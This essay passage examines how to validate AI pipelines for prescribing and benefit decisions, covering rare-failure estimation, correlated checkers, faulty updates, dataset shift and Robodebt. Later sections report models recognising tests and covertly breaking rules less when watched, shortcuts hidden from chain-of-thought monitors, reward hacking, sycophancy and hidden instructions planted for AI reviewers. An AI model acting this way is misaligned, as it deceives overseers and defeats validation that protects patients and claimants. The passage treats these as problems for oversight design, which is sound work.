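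In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. They now mainly doubted whether the simulated environment and the means of judging the answers were trustworthy. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that other people had read into their earlier paper. How much a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the developer can afford.

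If a developer cannot support the required failure rate, a regulator can openly accept a weaker figure or refuse the system. The difficulty of supporting such figures therefore doesn't make numerical targets for software a waste of effort, as some engineers conclude. It also doesn't justify certifying aircraft software on good practice alone, as others argue because a failure rate of one in a billion is impossible to demonstrate. Standards bodies have not resolved the problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* observes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

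### Looking for a killing law

Companies that sterilise medicines can support a claimed failure rate of one in a million without testing three million units because they know how fast heat kills microbes. To do the same for AI, an engineer would need a variable that, like heat, changes the failure rate predictably and can make failures common enough to count.

Littlewood and Strigini thought that ordinary software had nothing like this, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under increasing amounts of some identifiable stress. Language models are more promising in one respect, because an engineer can gradually shift the probability of each possible next token.

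#### Making failures common enough to count

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) comes closest so far to a killing law. In the main example, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write programs that compare two secret codes without revealing anything through their running time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, which an attacker could exploit by timing it. After training, this happens too rarely to measure without a very large number of samples.

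Training changed the probability of each possible next token u, so the researchers reverse that change and exaggerate the reversal:

log p_α(u) = log p_base(u) + α[log p_base(u) − log p_trained(u)] − log Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the model before training. Higher values give artificial models that fail more often as α rises. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or about 12%.

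Over part of the range, the logarithm of the failure rate is nearly linear in α. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the slope from the token probabilities in the failures they collected, then extend the line back to the trained model. For example, if the failure rate fell to a fifth each time α decreased by 1, lowering α from 4.5 to −1 would reduce a failure rate of 12% to about one in 58,000.

They compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three of the count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 marked answers, whereas direct counting could need hundreds of thousands. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri had earlier used a similar method on another small model.

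The method worked less well on longer code, which can fail in several ways. One estimate was five times too high, and another was about an eighth of the measured rate, which is the dangerous kind of error for a certifier. Reichherzer and colleagues also tested only one family of trained models, on fixed prompts and short programming tasks, and a program could check with certainty whether each answer was wrong. Their method needs the token probabilities from both versions of the model, which a hospital buying a commercial service would probably not have.

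Nobody has shown that the line continues to one in a million, and AI testing has no obvious equivalent of the resistant spores that give sterilisation a safety margin.

#### A small change in wording

An estimate for one prompt may also reveal very little about the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steered models towards harmful answers, then gave each answer a weight to correct for the steering:

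estimated rate = (1/k) Σ hᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here hᵢ is 1 if answer i is harmful and 0 if not, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the steered one. This let them estimate rates of harmful answers of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

They then had another AI reword each request in 25 ordinary ways. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. That is a 300-million-fold increase from a change in wording, whereas changing the label on a bottle does not affect how well steam at 121 °C sterilizes it. A developer who wanted to certify a pipeline would have to measure the risk over the whole range of things users might write.

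#### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to estimate that range in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measured the probability that the model would give a particular bad answer to each of up to 1,000 test questions, then used the ten riskiest questions to predict how risky the worst question would be among tens of thousands.

They rely on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as floods. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of questions each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the bad answer, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third twice more, to about −2.7 and then −1.8, the worst question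 in 100,000 will have about a one-in-60 chance of producing the bad answer, far higher than the chance for any question tested.

For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time. The average error across all their settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. A sterilisation engineer could not work with errors that large, though they may be tolerable to a developer who only wants a warning.

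The forecasts also assume that the test questions come from the same source as the questions in real use, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the sources differ. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* concludes that the method usually errs on the safe side by predicting too many failures. The method can predict too few when the test set happens to miss a rare type of question that often causes failure. Abbott's bottle caps posed the same kind of danger, one that nobody had thought to test for.

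#### Predictions checked after release

OpenAI has compared the rates of misbehaviour it predicted before releasing a model with the rates found in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and again in real conversations after release. The predictions for three models were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates.

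The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a type of cheating. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, especially in the tools the model could use. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although it was usually more accurate when a rate changed substantially.

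This is a sensible way to validate a pipeline, similar to how drug companies qualify a process on the real equipment. But it measures rates of a few in 100,000 by examining very large samples, and demonstrating a lower rate would take even more clean trials. A few researchers have tried to estimate lower rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by splitting a rare event into a series of less rare steps. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of disaster without first finding an input that causes one, but presents this as an open research problem. For now, a developer cannot use any of these methods to support a one-in-a-million claim about a prescribing or benefits pipeline.

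### Multiplying imperfect checks

A developer might instead put several imperfect checks in series. If a pipeline is wrong in 1% of cases and two checkers each miss 1% of its errors, one output in a million would be wrong after both checks. The developer could establish each 1% rate with a few hundred or a few thousand cases.

As with the two checks on a sterilisation record, this works only if the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose that 99% of errors are easy to spot and each checker misses one in 1,000 of them, but the remaining 1% are subtle and each checker misses half. Each checker then misses about 0.6% of all errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same error one time in 28,000. They will actually do so one time in 400, because both tend to miss the subtle errors. A third checker of the same kind would only reduce this to one in 800.

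Software engineers tested the idea by having separate teams write the same program. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separate teams can make similar mistakes, and that some inputs are harder for everyone. A later review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity*, finds clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

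A developer cannot easily show that two checkers are independent either. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. Ruling out rare joint failures would take about as many tests as the developer had hoped to avoid by using two checkers.

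AI models seem to share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. That comparison included GPT-4o, which is now old, but the first paper's finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect better models' errors to be more independent.

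In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With so many shared errors, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Requiring the models to agree would work better than having them vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so if an agency accepted only unanimous answers and sent the other questions to a person, at most 1.6% of questions could produce a wrong answer that nobody reviewed. The agency might have to send many questions for review, and 1.6% is still 16,000 times one in a million.

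Developers can do better with a check that works differently. A short program that rejects doses above a fixed maximum will not misunderstand a patient's history as a second language model might. It may even contain no faults, and Littlewood and Strigini suggest collecting evidence for that "probability of perfection". If a pipeline orders an excessive dose once in 1,000 cases and experts are justifiably 99% sure that the dose checker is perfect, the chance of an excessive dose getting through is at most one in 100,000. But this figure combines the frequency of excessive orders with the experts' doubt about the checker. If the checker is faulty, excessive doses could get through as often as once in 1,000 cases.

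### One in a million, or better than a doctor

The one-in-a-million standard suits sterile medicines because a contaminated infusion can kill, the patient cannot see the danger, and sterilisation can meet the standard at reasonable cost. An AI pipeline needs a similar standard if a single bad output could cause a disaster, or if an operator runs it at enormous scale with no later safeguard. One example would be software that sets the rate of a morphine pump with no limit on the dose. Even one in a million may be too high for some uses. Angell and colleagues note that a model with that failure rate would still produce about one harmful answer a day if it received a million requests a day.

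Validation cannot yet demonstrate such low error rates for open-ended outputs, so a developer would have to either restrict the outputs until an exact check could catch the disastrous ones or limit the harm each output could do. For example, a mechanical limit on a morphine pump's flow would probably improve safety more than another million test cases.

For most prescriptions and official decisions, it is reasonable to compare an AI's error rate with that of the people who do this work now. The draft EU rules on AI in drug factories make the same comparison. A regulator applying it to prescribing would need to know how often doctors get prescriptions wrong.

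For the 2012 study *Investigating the prevalence and causes of prescribing errors in general practice*, commissioned by Britain's General Medical Council, Avery, Barber and colleagues had pharmacists examine 6,048 prescription items from 15 English practices. About 5% contained a prescribing or monitoring error, such as a missing blood test, and one in 550 contained a severe error.

A developer could realistically show that a pipeline does better than this. About 1,650 cases without a severe error would put the upper limit on the severe error rate at one in 550. A pipeline ten times as safe as the doctors would still have about a one-in-four chance of making a severe error in such a trial, so the assessor should plan a larger trial that allows a few. If the trial had 3,500 cases and allowed up to two severe errors, that pipeline would pass about 97% of the time. At five minutes a case, the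 review would take roughly 290 hours.

The pipeline and the doctors must be compared on the same kind of work. Acne creams are easier to prescribe safely than the full range of medicines in general practice, so a pipeline that prescribed only acne creams could beat the one-in-550 figure and still be worse than a doctor treating acne. Pharmacists should also judge the doctors' and the pipeline's prescriptions by the same rules, without knowing which is which.

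Matching doctors' average error rate may still not be enough. A doctor who misremembers an interaction between two drugs endangers their own patients, and a colleague may know better. A pipeline with the same gap could repeat the mistake for every patient who takes both drugs, at every clinic that uses it. If one patient in 1,000 took both, a trial with 3,500 cases would include only three or four such patients. The assessor would need to test dangerous drug combinations separately, with enough cases of each, even if the overall error rate was low.

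## Whether a validated pipeline stays as it was validated

Supporters of process certification and supporters of individual sign-off also disagree about how long a test result stays valid. A trial of 3,500 cases measures how the pipeline performed at the time, on the patients who came in that month. The pipeline may have changed by the time another patient comes in a year later.

Drug manufacturers have the same problem. FDA expects them to keep a process in a state of control even as materials, equipment, staff and procedures change. For process models, it asks whether the model's assumptions hold during routine production and whether the company would notice if an assumption failed.

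An assessor could ask the same about an AI pipeline. Relying on a validation result means making four assumptions, each of which has already failed in at least one case: that the software in use is the software that went through the trial, that the cases are similar to those in the trial, that the model behaves as it did then, and that the signals the operator watches still mean what they meant then.

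### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and restoring the earlier version took about 24 hours.

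The update had been through the company's normal checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so their impression was the only evidence against release. OpenAI released the update because of the good evaluation and user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

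The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An engineer who varied dryer settings one at a time could similarly miss an interaction between them.

The testers were like a Qualified Person who notices something that no procedure covers, except that they could not refuse the release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release on this kind of judgement even when the metrics look good. That is a good argument for letting someone veto each new version, which takes far less work than having someone sign each output.

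### Faults outside the model

A pipeline can also change while the model stays the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) dates the first to 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

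The share of misrouted requests depended on where customers bought the model. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. At the peak, a hospital using Sonnet 4 through Amazon would have been about 90 times less exposed than one buying directly from Anthropic, but a certificate that named only the model would have covered both.

The third fault was the hardest to find. To save time, the software used an approximate method to pick the most likely next tokens, and under some conditions this method dropped the most likely one. Engineers had added a workaround for a different symptom in December 2024, and it happened to hide this fault. They removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Abbott had made the same kind of mistake when it replaced a bottle cap without knowing that the old one was holding back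 bacteria.

Anthropic's evaluations missed all this. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as explaining that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that privacy controls kept engineers from looking at many of the bad conversations. Detailed user reports helped identify the faults, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). A prescribing service could rely less on such reports, because a patient has no way of knowing that a prescription came from a misconfigured server, whereas a programmer notices when code stops working.

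The company then promised more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on its live systems. A few months later it had more trouble, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its programming tools worse. One was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn, so Claude kept working without its earlier reasons for what it was doing. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

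Another change added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing showed no decline, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Drops of this size are easy to miss. If a pipeline's score fell from 80% to 77%, a developer would need to test each version on about 2,900 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, or fewer if both versions ran on the same cases.

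#### Approving changes in advance

Forbidding all changes would not be safe either, because a prescribing pipeline needs new drug warnings and security fixes. For AI medical devices, FDA handles this with a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, FDA, 2025). FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again for each one. Other changes can still require a new application (*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

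The maker of software that reads retinal photographs might plan to retrain it each year on photographs from new clinics. The plan could keep the pass marks from the original trial and require separate results for each type of camera.

FDA already gives drug factories a smaller version of this freedom. Under its draft guidance on testing during production, staff can make minor adjustments without asking the quality unit each time, as long as the adjustments stay within justified limits that the unit has approved. The unit still checks the effects of those adjustments in its usual review of each batch.

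These plans work for changes that a manufacturer foresees and controls. Anthropic's load-balancing change was routine, and probably nobody would have listed it in a plan. The EU's draft Annex 22 is broader because it has companies consider retesting when anything in the surrounding system changes. But a company that rents its model from a developer may never hear about such a change. It would need a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. It should also run a fixed set of test cases through the live service every day to catch unannounced changes.

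### Patients and applicants change too

Even a frozen pipeline can fail because its inputs change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2021) found that the model's alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43% as the pandemic arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient had more than doubled without any change to the software.

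Staff noticed because false alarms are a nuisance. If the model had instead raised fewer alarms and missed more cases of sepsis, the problem could have lasted much longer.

An operator can compare incoming records with the ones used in validation, as tablet makers do with Hotelling's T², but this does not catch a change in what a familiar record indicates. A temperature of 39 °C looks the same in the data whichever infection causes it. To detect such a change, the operator has to find out later what was wrong with the patients.

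People applying for a benefit may learn how the system that assesses them works and prepare for it, which the spores in a steriliser's biological indicator cannot do. In the 1990s Colombia began using a household survey to give families a poverty score, and urban families who scored below 47 points could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that after the government released the formula to local officials, far more families suddenly scored just below the cut-off than just above it.

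Software that reads free text gives people more ways to influence the result than a survey does. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A test set of older papers would have contained no such instructions, because their writers had no AI reviewer to influence.

A trial before launch therefore tests the pipeline on people who have had no reason to adapt to it, and using the pipeline may itself raise the error rate. Keeping the rules secret would slow this, but would also deny honest claimants the reasons they need to challenge a refusal. It seems better to confirm the important facts with a source the applicant does not control, such as an employer or a hospital, and to keep investigating a random sample of claims in depth.

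### Models that recognise a test

A steriliser runs the same way whether or not an inspector is in the room, but a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

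This matters for validation only if models also behave differently when they think they are being tested, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained two models not to break rules covertly. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions during tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also reasoned more often that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this kind of reasoning and more common when they reduced it. So the training probably worked less well than the drop in covert actions suggests, though nobody can say by how much.

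Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. Researchers suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more often.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. Developers now look for this too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

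The effect on a validation result could be large. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of the test cases and behaves perfectly on those, but has an error rate of p whenever it does not suspect a test. The trial will then show an error rate of about

(1 − r) × p

If the model recognised 90% of the cases as tests and made no errors on them, a true error rate of 1% would be measured as 0.1%. In a trial of 3,000 cases with no errors, only 300 would be evidence about real use, so the highest plausible error rate would be 1% instead of 0.1%.

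This worry is exaggerated for many medical errors. If a model lacks information about a drug interaction, guessing that it is in a trial will not supply it. The danger is greater where the model can vary how thoroughly it works or how honestly it reports that work. For example, it might open every laboratory result during a trial, but skip some in ordinary use and still write that it had checked them.

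Regulators have met a cruder version of this problem. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas nobody sets out to teach a language model to spot tests. But researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust while the cars were driving, and the same approach should work for AI. An operator can pick real outputs at random after the pipeline has produced them and have experts check them thoroughly. Because the outputs are picked afterwards, nothing distinguishes the cases that will be checked while the model is working on them. Before release, the closest a developer can get to this is replaying real conversations, as OpenAI has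 done.

### A signal that stops tracking behaviour

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator can scan this text for signs of trouble. The text is a surrogate measurement, and it is useful as long as it tends to reveal when a model takes an improper shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

Google has published a case in which this relationship weakened. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage from the Gemini 4 Argon report. In a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also fell on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the course of training:

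- Language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An operator who counted suspicious phrases would have seen a large improvement while the model's conduct was getting worse. If the 26% reflects the true number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was not available to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

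OpenAI researchers had reported the same pattern in 2025, and the signal is incomplete even without such a penalty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. More recent research, covered in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), suggests that monitoring can fail when the written reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

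Tablet makers can safely use surrogate measurements because nothing in the factory pushes the surrogate away from what it stands for. For example, they judge the moisture of granules by the temperature of the air leaving the dryer, and the drying process doesn't weaken the link between the two. Training a model on its own monitoring signal can weaken that kind of link, because it rewards the model for producing the right signal whether or not its outputs are good.

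Keeping the signal out of training is therefore a sensible condition for a certificate, but it may not be enough. A developer who discards every version that the monitor flags could produce the same effect more slowly. The operator should also regularly compare the signal with more direct evidence, as a tablet maker compares its near-infrared readings with laboratory results. For a prescribing pipeline, a system log showing that it retrieved a patient's kidney test is much better evidence than the model's statement that it looked at the test.

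### Finding and reopening affected outputs

Third, under FDA's draft guidance, process models must be able to adapt to unplanned disturbances and keep bad material from continuing through production, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). On a continuous line, a valve can divert the affected powder before it becomes tablets. An AI pipeline's outputs usually go straight to people, so many will already have had an effect by the time anyone notices a fault.

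The delay can be considerable. In a clinic whose pipeline issues 1,000 outputs a week, doctors might check a random 100 and catch 45% of the errors in them. If the error rate jumped from 0.1% to 1%, they would find their first error after about two weeks on average, by which time about 22 wrong outputs would have gone out. That one error would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, since doctors would find one about every five months even at the old rate.

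Once the clinic knows about a fault, it needs to know which outputs to re-examine. If a fault like Anthropic's first one affected 0.8% of 10,000 prescriptions, a log that identified them would let the staff check only those 80, which would take about seven hours at five minutes each. Without the log, they would have to check all 10,000, which would take more than 800 hours. Because the model itself was not at fault, the log would have to record the server and its settings as well as the model's version, the instructions and the data retrieved. It would also have to protect patients' privacy while still allowing an investigation, and Anthropic found that difficult.

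Records also have to be kept long enough to trace errors discovered late. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but some errors take years to come to light. At Devonport, investigators could not trace most of the bottles after only a few months.

An operator also needs to be able to stop the pipeline. OpenAI could withdraw its update within a day because it still had the earlier version. An agency that has dismissed the officials who used to handle claims has no such fallback, and its managers will be tempted to call a worrying signal a false alarm. Before granting a certificate, an assessor should ask to see the fallback working and find out who can order a stop without permission from anyone who stands to lose from it.

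Reopening cases is different from letting people appeal. Mr D eventually got his Australian visa back, but that didn't help anyone else whose tribunal record had been entered the same way. When one case reveals a fault in a shared process, the operator has to look for the other affected cases itself.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved no machine learning, shows how serious the consequences can be when a government fails to do this. From 2015 the government used software to compare the fortnightly income that benefit recipients had reported with the annual figures held by the tax office. If the figures disagreed and the person did not supply details, the software could divide the annual income evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

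Many people on benefits work for only part of the year. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,525 altogether, when they owed nothing.

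The arithmetic was right every time, so a log showing that the software ran as specified would have revealed no fault. The error was the assumption that people earn steadily, which was false from the start. Ordinary validation, such as comparing a few hundred calculated debts with people's actual payslips, would have exposed it.

The scheme grew until the government was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

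The royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts to be calculated this way. From March 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings for the people concerned, did not appeal, and kept using the method for everyone else. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a case Deanna Amato had brought to the Federal Court.

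In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. These two payments come to about 78 cents for every dollar it had wrongly collected, on top of the refunds and the cancelled debts. The royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued the sons for money.

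Robodebt's errors were unusually easy to correct once the government accepted that it had to, because every case involved the same mistake, the amounts were on record, and money can be repaid. A language model that had misjudged disability claims for four years might have made many different mistakes, and somebody would have to decide each claim again, in some cases without medical evidence that no longer exists.
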